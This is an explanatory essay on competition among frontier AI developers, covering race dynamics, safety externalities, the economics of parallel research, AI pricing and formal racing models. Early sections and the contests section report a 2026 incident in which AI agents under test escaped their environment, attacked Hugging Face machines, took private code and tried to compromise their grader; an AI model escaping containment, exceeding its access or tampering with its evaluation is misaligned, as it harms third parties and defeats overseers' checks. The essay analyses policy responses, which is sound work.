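# Competition between AI developers: when to leave it alone, guide it, manage it or avoid it

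## What AI developers compete for and who can change it

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 there are only a handful. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train large models. All five have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also lists Nvidia, whose main business is AI chips, as a signatory. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build capable models too, and the fear of losing to China strongly influences American policy.

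As with other products, competition between AI developers speeds up improvement, lowers prices and lets several approaches be tried at once. It can also push each developer to take risks that affect everyone. A legislator, a competition authority or a laboratory's board can respond in different ways, and the choice depends on what the developers are competing for and how much they lose by being careful.

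The question became urgent in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, and they also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, and that OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for "pacing", or deliberately slowing capability development so that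 safety work can keep up. Within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. They wanted to slow down together because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had already made this point in a joint statement, adding that the tools for slowing down jointly do not exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

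### The prizes

Of the things AI developers compete for, customers and investors are the easiest to measure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. At the end of September it had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. These figures come from the company's own filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI, its closest competitor, has cut the prices of its cheaper models and hurried to secure investors before Anthropic listed, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters and are cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

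According to Anthropic (2026), its final listing was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic planned to sell a further $26 billion of shares privately to companies that included its rivals Google and Microsoft. Google therefore competes with a company in which it is also an investor, and a competition authority would want to consider that when judging how far the two are rivals.

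Much of the money goes into computing power, which a developer needs to train its next model and serve its current one. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, close to four times as much as a year earlier, and another $5 billion in the third quarter. Skilled staff are even scarcer, and they choose between employers partly on reputation. Developers also compete for technical leadership, because the best model attracts customers, capital and recruits. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute some of the technology's leaps to this contest to build the more powerful model.

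Governments compete for national advantage, and American officials describe this competition as all or nothing. Donald Trump said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

### An ordinary market and a race

Whether such prizes endanger anyone depends largely on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each have half of a $10 billion-a-year market for coding assistants. One of them wants to spend three extra months testing a new model for safety. In an ordinary market, it loses perhaps a tenth of its customers for those three months and then wins them back, so the delay costs it $125 million.

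Now suppose that the first developer to reach the next level of capability takes $9 billion of the $10 billion and the other gets $1 billion. This is a race, meaning competition in which coming first earns much more than coming second. With even chances, each developer can still expect $5 billion. But if three months of testing cut a developer's chance of coming first from 50 to 20 percent, its expected income drops to $2.6 billion (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1). The same test now costs $2.4 billion, about nineteen times as much. The expected cost of caution in a race is the gap between first and second prize multiplied by the fall in the chance of coming first (here, $8 billion × 0.3).

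The actual rivalry has something of both. WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck since 2023, which suggests that coming first has not so far brought a large and lasting advantage. The case for calling it a race rests on what may come next. Amodei argues that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If a lead of a few months can compound in that way, first place becomes worth far more than it has been. This isn't settled, though Trump and Bessent talk as if it were. The belief itself does harm, because a developer or government that expects the winner to take everything will sacrifice almost any amount of safety to avoid coming second.

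### Why developers who want safety may still cut corners

Skipping the test also has a cost, most of which falls on others. If each skipped test adds a 1 percent chance, over the year, of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, its expected damage is $10 billion. If $100 billion of the trillion would fall on each of the two developers, through lost trust and new restrictions, the one that skips the test counts $1 billion of the expected damage and leaves out the other $9 billion. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet, and a developer's hazard externality is the part of that danger it creates for others. The July attack was a small example, in which the intrusion was into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI reported no harm to its own customer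 data, products or services.

Merging all the AI developers into one would end the race but would not remove the externality, because a monopolist would ignore other people's losses just as readily.

The table below shows the choice the two developers face when both the race and the hazard are present. Each cell gives their expected results in billions of dollars a year, net of each developer's share of the expected damage.

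| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 5, B 5 | A 1.6, B 6.4 |
| **A skips the test** | A 6.4, B 1.6 | A 3, B 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6.4 by skipping and 5 by testing. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 1.6 by testing. So A skips testing whether or not B tests, B reasons the same way, and they get 3 each when they could have had 5 each by both testing. Everybody else bears a further $16 billion of expected damage. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, but who both do worse if they both inform than if they both keep quiet.

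In the ordinary market the trap disappears. A developer that skipped the test there would gain $125 million of its rival's business and take on $1 billion of expected damage, so both would test. The hazard is the same in the two cases, and only the size of the first prize has changed. (If a developer's own share of the damage fell below $125 million, it would skip the test even in the ordinary market, which is one reason to care about who pays after an accident.)

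In practice, developers act in turn and watch each other, so the dilemma tends to become a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its precautions for fear of losing to a rival that already has. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent: pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. This happened even though aviation has a government regulator, which frontier AI in the United States lacks.

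In a race to the top, by contrast, rivals raise their precautions in turn because customers, staff or regulators reward the safest developer. In the example, suppose customers who care about safety move $1.9 billion of business from a developer that skips testing to a rival that tests. The developer that skips testing then gets $4.5 billion instead of $6.4 billion, and the one that tests gets $3.5 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Testing now pays better than skipping it, whatever the rival does. Any shift above $1.4 billion has this effect.

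Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues from Anthropic's recruitment that a force of that size exists in the real market. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures to support it. He grants that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company which leads in order to pull others upward also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic's example draws rivals into both races at once, which is a bad tradeoff for anyone who thinks that even the "top" is well short of safe. He adds that candidates may praise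 a practice just because they want the job.

Seven years earlier, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) listed five conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. A larger shared benefit from safety raises the 5. Less exposure to a rival's cheating raises the 1.6, less advantage from cheating lowers the 6.4, and a worse shared disaster lowers the 3. The fifth condition is trust, which does not help in a true prisoner's dilemma because A would skip the test even if it were certain that B would test. Trust matters once the 6.4 falls below 5, because each developer then prefers to test as long as the other does.

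What developers need in order to slow down depends largely on which situation they are in. According to The New Indian Express, a preprint from KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute analyses a two-player race and finds four possible outcomes: both sides pause; both race; both want to pause but keep racing for fear that the other will cheat; or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Rival chief executives who say publicly that they would slow down together are in effect claiming to be in the third situation, where they mainly need a credible agreement. If they are wrong about themselves, or about China, they will also need penalties.

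### Four responses, and who can use them

Leaving competition alone means relying only on ordinary law, which is reasonable where the prize for coming first is modest or the benefits of speed are large. Guiding it means changing what is rewarded, for instance through liability for damage or government purchasing. This changes the numbers in the table, but each developer still chooses for itself. Managing it means setting common limits on how rivals compete, so that neither can skip the test. Avoiding it means reducing the number of rivals or stopping the contested activity.

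A developer acting alone has the least power to change the competition. It can slow down or add precautions while its rivals remain free not to, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and it can hope that others follow its example. It can also leave the race, but its rivals will carry on. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei concedes self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

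An industry body can guide its members and, to a limited extent, manage them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a private regulator to evaluate its plants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a similar body, modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to do this without government oversight and hope to start by early 2027, according to people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body has no power over a developer that doesn't join. It is also constrained by antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States), which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement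 to slow development as a plain restriction of output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it lawful.

A competition authority enforces competition law. It can leave safety cooperation alone or guide it by announcing in advance what it will tolerate, and it can influence the number of rivals through its power over mergers. It has no general power to write safety standards. The American authorities seem unwilling to do much to accommodate safety cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", while the Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

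A legislature can use all four responses because it can make a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every developer in the race. In the United States, Amodei has outlined a law that would manage competition by having independent testers examine new models and letting the government block unsafe ones. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid competition by banning "superintelligent" AI outright (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* covers both proposals). The Trump administration has so far preferred the voluntary accord, which, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, has no formal means of enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies police themselves at all, since they are racing for market share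 and investors' money, and Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. This is a reason not to let the companies set the pace, rather than a reason not to slow down.

No national law binds a developer in another country, so only several states acting together can manage or call off a race that crosses borders. The United States and China have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting incidents. Any more ambitious agreement would need a way to verify compliance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other states could not detect from a distance. Similarly, The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering routine questions.

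## Estimating what competition adds

Guiding, managing or avoiding competition each means giving up some of what competition provides, so a legislator or a board needs at least a rough idea of how much that is. The wider search, faster progress and lower prices that competition brings can all be estimated, at least crudely. (It is also a check on concentrated power, which no price index captures.)

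### Parallel search

Suppose five teams are working on the same problem, each with a different approach that has a 0.3 chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.83. If all five teams use the same approach, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 0.3. Adding a team therefore helps only if it adds a new approach. Three teams with three approaches (0.66) do better than five teams with two (0.51).

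Each additional approach also adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points and the fifth by only 7. Losing one of five developers would therefore matter much less than losing one of two, as long as the remaining four are doing different things.

In practice, approaches usually share some assumptions. Suppose all five depend on one, such as that models will keep improving as developers train them with more computing power, and that it has an even chance of being right. If each approach works with probability 0.6 when the assumption is right and never works when it is wrong, each team still has a 0.3 chance, as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or 0.49, and adding more teams can't raise it above 0.5.

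Frontier developers keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders can't say exactly how much their methods differ. Their releases suggest that they converge quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in late 2024. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (then xAI) each had one, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The developers therefore look more like teams with a shared assumption than independent ones.

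Developers still differ somewhat in their approaches. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with about a seventh of the computing power used for OpenAI's GPT-5, and reached nearly the same score eight months later. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and other developers also became more efficient in those eight months. Still, a developer that has trouble buying the best chips has a reason to try methods that its richer rivals don't.

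Rivals also have a reason to copy each other more than is good for everyone else. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) starts from the fact that society needs a problem solved only once, by anyone, while each research team wants to be the one that solves it. Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for a $10 billion prize, and A's approach has a 0.3 chance of working. If B copies it, they succeed or fail together, and B has an even chance of the prize if they succeed, so B's expected winnings are $1.5 billion. If B tries a different approach with a 0.15 chance of working, B wins outright if only that approach works and has an even chance if both do, so B's expected winnings are about $1.3 billion. B therefore copies A, although trying the different approach would have raised the chance of a solution from 0.3 to about 0.4.

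Later work mostly reaches similar conclusions. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2017) finds that competing innovators crowd into the areas with the highest returns, because nobody owns an unsolved problem and everyone can race to solve it. *The road not taken* finds that, in a large class of models, the market always invests too little in the variety of approaches to making a product more cheaply.

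Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, reach a stronger result: the number of projects doesn't depend on the number of firms. If two successful firms would compete away each other's profit, an additional project earns a profit only when every other project fails, whether the others belong to rivals or to the same firm. One company with five projects then searches as widely as five companies with one each. The result doesn't hold if rivals compete less fiercely, but it is a good reason not to measure variety by counting developers. A competition authority would learn more by asking a developer which lines of research it is pursuing that its rivals are not.

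### Whether rivals invent more

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether competition makes companies invent more. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the dispute to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a new product costs $2 billion to develop and would then earn its inventor $5 billion. Schumpeter worried that if rivals could copy it at once, competition would drive the price down to cost, the inventor would earn nothing and nobody would spend the $2 billion. Inventors need some hope of monopoly profit, which is why patents exist.

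Arrow asked who gains most from inventing. If a new product would earn $5 billion, a newcomer gains the full amount. A monopolist whose older product already earns $4 billion gains only $1 billion, because the new product would replace the old one, so it has less reason to invent. Google, which earns most of its money from search advertising, faces this problem whenever a chatbot answers a question that would otherwise have gone to its search engine.

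Gilbert and Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the monopolist can still have the stronger incentive. If the newcomer's arrival would split the market and leave each firm with $2 billion, the monopolist loses $3 billion by not getting there first, while the newcomer gains only $2 billion by entering.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that both sides could be right, at different levels of competition. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin in an industry, so 1 means perfect competition and 0.9 means a margin of 10 percent. Across 354 industry-years, innovation rose as competition increased and then fell, forming an inverted U.

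Their preferred curve makes the expected number of patents proportional to exp(387.46c − 204.55c²), where c is the measure of competition. Expected patents peak at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55) = 0.947, a profit margin of about 5 percent, close to that of the median industry. They are 36 percent below the peak at a margin of 10 percent and 44 percent below it at a margin of zero.

Innovation can itself change how much competition there is, for instance when an inventor drives its rivals out. Aghion and colleagues therefore also estimated their curve using changes in competition that came from government policy, and found that it hardly changed. The policies were the Thatcher privatizations, the European single market and the remedies that the British merger authority imposed.

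Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a lot to gain by pulling a step ahead. A firm that has fallen behind can only hope to catch up and then share a meagre profit, so fierce competition discourages it. When competition is weak, most industries consist of evenly matched firms under little pressure, and more competition gives them a stronger reason to get ahead. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead, and the industry spends most of its time with a discouraged firm trailing behind.

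Other studies have found the inverted U less robust than its reputation suggests. *Innovation and competition* (Correa, 2012) used the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, with a positive relationship between competition and innovation before it and no relationship after. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reproduced the inverted U with a different method, but only by assuming, as the original paper had, that every industry follows a curve of the same shape. Gelman also notes in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025) that the original curves fit the data poorly in the declining part, the part that made the paper famous. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the relationship is on average more positive than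 negative. Griffith was one of the original paper's five authors, so this judgment isn't independent, but they do list the contrary studies.

Trying to place frontier developers on this curve would be a mistake. Current profit margins are a poor guide to companies that are spending heavily on products they have yet to sell, and British industry in the 1970s and 1980s was very different from AI. The explanation for the curve applies to AI better than the curve itself. Aghion and colleagues found that competition has a stronger effect where rivals are closely matched. The leading AI developers are closely matched, so more pressure on them probably means faster progress.

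Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. Its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, rose by about 8 points a year at the frontier before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Just before the pace picked up, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, which had led for a year. But developers also turned to reasoning models at roughly that time, and we can't tell from a single episode how much of the speedup came from competitive pressure and how much from the new technique.

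### When rivals spend too much

Rivalry can produce more inventions and still cost more than the extra inventions are worth. In the earlier example of independent approaches, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the fourth team raises the chance of a solution by 10.3 percentage points. If a solution is worth $10 billion and each team costs $1 billion, that increase is worth $1.03 billion, slightly more than the team costs. A fifth team would add only $0.72 billion, so society does best with four teams, which leave it $3.6 billion better off on average.

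Now suppose the winner keeps the whole $10 billion. A team deciding whether to enter considers its own chance of winning, much of which it takes from the other teams. With nine teams, each has a 10.7 percent chance, worth $1.07 billion, so even the ninth enters. The chance that somebody succeeds rises from 76 to 96 percent, but the five extra teams cost $5 billion, and the net benefit to society falls to only $0.6 billion.

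Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models a race in which a firm that spends more has a better chance of making the discovery in any given month. Each firm ignores the fact that its success makes its rivals' spending worthless, so firms spend too much and too many enter. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, competition in research can also produce more innovation than is best for society, and produce it too fast. Tandon, in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, accepts that some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows what will work, but shows that competition can easily produce too much of it.

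These theories differ more on risk than on speed. Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that winner-takes-all rewards make research too fast, but they expect rivals to choose projects that are too risky, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that rivals may take too few risks. A board therefore can't tell from this literature whether competition is making its own research too risky or too cautious.

However, inventions also help people who didn't pay for them, including rivals. Griffith and Van Reenen report that this benefit is larger than the waste from rivals taking business from each other in most studies that have tried to measure both. That evidence suggests that companies in general do too little research.

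AI development probably produces a lot of both outside benefits and duplicated work. The quick spread of reasoning models is an outside benefit of the kind those studies measure, since OpenAI's rivals learned that the method worked without having to discover it themselves. But each rival then had to train its own version. Part of Anthropic's computing bill went to reaching a level that OpenAI was reaching at the same time, though much of that computing served customers. When the invention itself may be dangerous, developing it too fast risks harm as well as wasted money.

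### Contests and what they reward

A contest can deliberately create the benefits of parallel search. The organizer sets a shared test and anyone can try any approach to it, so the organizer doesn't need to know in advance which approach is better. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. None of the 15 finalists got further than about seven miles. In October 2005, with the prize doubled, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's car, which had learned from data to recognize drivable ground, beat two from Carnegie Mellon University, whose team had relied more on planning the route in detail beforehand.

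CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. A prediction that scores about 90 out of 100 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best scores had stayed at around 40 or below for a decade before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The shared test made it obvious that this was a breakthrough and what to copy, and by the next contest most of the leading entrants were building on AlphaFold. A good test encourages entrants to try different approaches, but it can discourage this once one of them wins convincingly.

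Contestants in a shared test optimize for the test, which never quite matches the goal. DARPA's desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public 15 years later, and most of those years went into problems that the course had left out.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversation in a popular ranking, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version came second, while the one Meta released came 32nd. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further by trying to compromise their grader.

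Organizers can make cheating harder by keeping the questions secret, as CASP does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, does the same in its test of realistic office work. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the answers, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. Customers, investors and journalists use such scores to decide who is ahead, so if the tests reward coding and mathematics, developers will compete on those. They will compete on safety only if somebody builds a test or a prize for it.

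### Prices, entry and the lead

So far, the AI market looks competitive for users. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Over the same period, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models from 22 to 453. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and most leave that group within a few months.

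The benefit of a fall in price also depends on how much people buy. Suppose the price of a unit falls from $10 to $2 and use grows from 100 million units to 1 billion. Users save $0.8 billion on the units they would have bought anyway. Counting an $8 saving on all 1 billion units would give $8 billion, which overstates the benefit because people wouldn't have bought most of those units at $10. If demand rises steadily as the price falls, the benefit is halfway between the two figures, at $4.4 billion.

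Not all of that is due to competition. Better chips and algorithms would lower a monopolist's costs too, and it would pass on some of the saving. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist cuts its price by half of any fall in costs, while perfect competitors cut theirs by the whole amount. The 80 percent figure doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs, but OpenAI's recent price cuts suggest that competition explains a good part of it.

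A company's bill can also rise while the price index falls. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the OECD warns that agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but an agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much, though the agent may well do more for the money.

The leading AI model has changed often since early 2024, but the leading company has changed less often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and half of them held it for about seven weeks or less. Some replaced a model from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini. From August 2025 to June 2026, nearly every leading model was OpenAI's. The clearest exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led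 for 23 days.

The leads have also been small. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. One company was usually first, but not by enough for most customers to notice.

The gaps between companies give a crude estimate of how much speed one developer adds. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic took eight weeks to match GPT-5.2 Pro and twelve weeks to match GPT-5.4 Pro. If OpenAI had not existed, users might have waited two or three months longer for models that good. The same reasoning can be applied to whole groups of developers:

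| If users had to rely on | They would have waited, on average | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose weights anyone can download | 4 months | Since January 2026 |
| Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 |

Both rows come from Epoch AI's comparisons, and they probably understate the wait. Followers learn from leaders, so they would have been slower without one, and the leader would have been under less pressure without followers. Even if the true figures are twice as large, removing one of several closely matched developers would delay progress for users by months rather than years. The length of that delay should inform decisions about how much safety to trade for faster progress.

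### Chips and cloud services

The OECD is much less optimistic about competition in the chips and cloud computing that AI models rely on. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the specialized chips that train and run AI, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market. High fixed costs and long development times make both markets hard to enter. A market with 47 developers can therefore depend on very few suppliers, and if one of those suppliers fails or raises its prices, most of the developers will suffer at once. The developers may also all favour methods that run well on the same chips, which would give them another shared assumption.

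The large cloud companies also build models and sell the software people use them in. They can give their own models better terms, bundle them with other products and make switching expensive. The OECD points out that this can weaken competition even as model prices fall, so a competition authority that watches only prices would notice too late. Models that anyone can download and run have eased the problem by giving smaller companies a cheaper way to enter the market, although these models can also tie users to one developer's tools.

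One of the OECD brief's examples is Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to selected companies because of what the models could do in cyberattacks. The brief treats this safety measure as an undue advantage for those companies, which get the best model early and become harder for competitors to displace. A restriction that reduces the danger from a model may also strengthen the companies that are already ahead, and someone will have to decide which effect is larger.

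The OECD recommends watching these markets in real time, making it easier for users to switch, and examining partnerships as closely as takeovers. Google's and Microsoft's investments in Anthropic are examples of such partnerships. The OECD also warns that acting too early could hold back innovation, but that harm may be difficult to undo by the time it is clear.

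## Working out how a race lowers safety

In the earlier example, the two developers could only run the safety test or skip it. Real developers can take more or less care, and how much they take depends on how far ahead they are, how many rivals they have and how much they mind losing. Two mathematical models calculate how much care they would take. Most of the numbers in the models are guesses, so neither can forecast how dangerous AI will be. They are more useful for showing which features make a race dangerous and which conclusions depend on a doubtful assumption.

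### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

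Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below 0.4. Overtaking is worth 0.4 to the runner-up, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up overtakes. The leader has to cut its safety to prevent this. If it cuts to 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to overtake. That is worth 0.2, and so is letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking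 and the leader can stop cutting. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

In general, the runner-up is indifferent when s − lead = s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level and e is enmity. This gives the paper's formula, s = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model. It also derives the runner-up's safety level, which is 0.2 in this example. At that level, the runner-up is so close behind that the leader would lose the race if the leader raised its own safety level at all. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

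In the model, a lead is a fraction of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a developer six months, a lead of 0.2 is about five weeks. Either doubling the lead to ten weeks or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. Frontier developers are closely matched, which probably speeds up their progress but, according to this formula, also leaves the leader little room for caution.

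### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. When the maximum is high, capability matters more than willingness to take risks. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

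| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is the maximum possible gap divided by one more than the number of teams, so it shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

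When teams know nothing, each has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has. But the cut makes disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Two teams therefore take full precautions, while five each choose a safety level of 0.4.

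Information raises the danger because teams that know each other's capabilities can see when a gamble is worth taking. When two teams know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a weak team takes large risks to make up for its weakness. The winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut their precautions if they learn that they are close. The difference between the two cases grows as capability becomes more important. With two teams and a maximum capability of 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent if capabilities are private and 9.7 percent if they are public.

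Neither result holds for every setting of the model. With that maximum of 10 and private capabilities, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Public capabilities can also be safer than private ones when enmity is low and skill matters little. With both the maximum and enmity at 0.5, two teams cause a disaster 67 percent of the time if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added to their summary that the findings were a guide to safer development only if they also held in more realistic models.

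The finding about information holds only partly. In the original model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore gave the team with the lower score some chance of winning, and varied how much a small lead matters. They found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads are decisive. When they aren't, publicity does more good than harm, because teams that discover they are far apart have no reason to rush. In the case they plot, publicity becomes more dangerous than secrecy once a 0.2-point lead gives a team more than about a 77 percent chance of winning. The lead in AI has changed hands often since early 2024, so I'd be wary of an argument for secrecy that rests on the original result.

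The missile race of the 1950s shows how private information can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have given the United States less reason to hurry.

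A large lead isn't always safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and colleagues found that a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. A laggard that can't bear to lose may see taking the risk as its only chance to win.

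The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, although a developer can cause an accident without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither team knows either team's capability, each chooses up to a quarter less safety than in the original model. This is because part of the benefit of a team's caution now comes when its rival wins, and the team values that outcome less than winning itself.

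### The price of one more month

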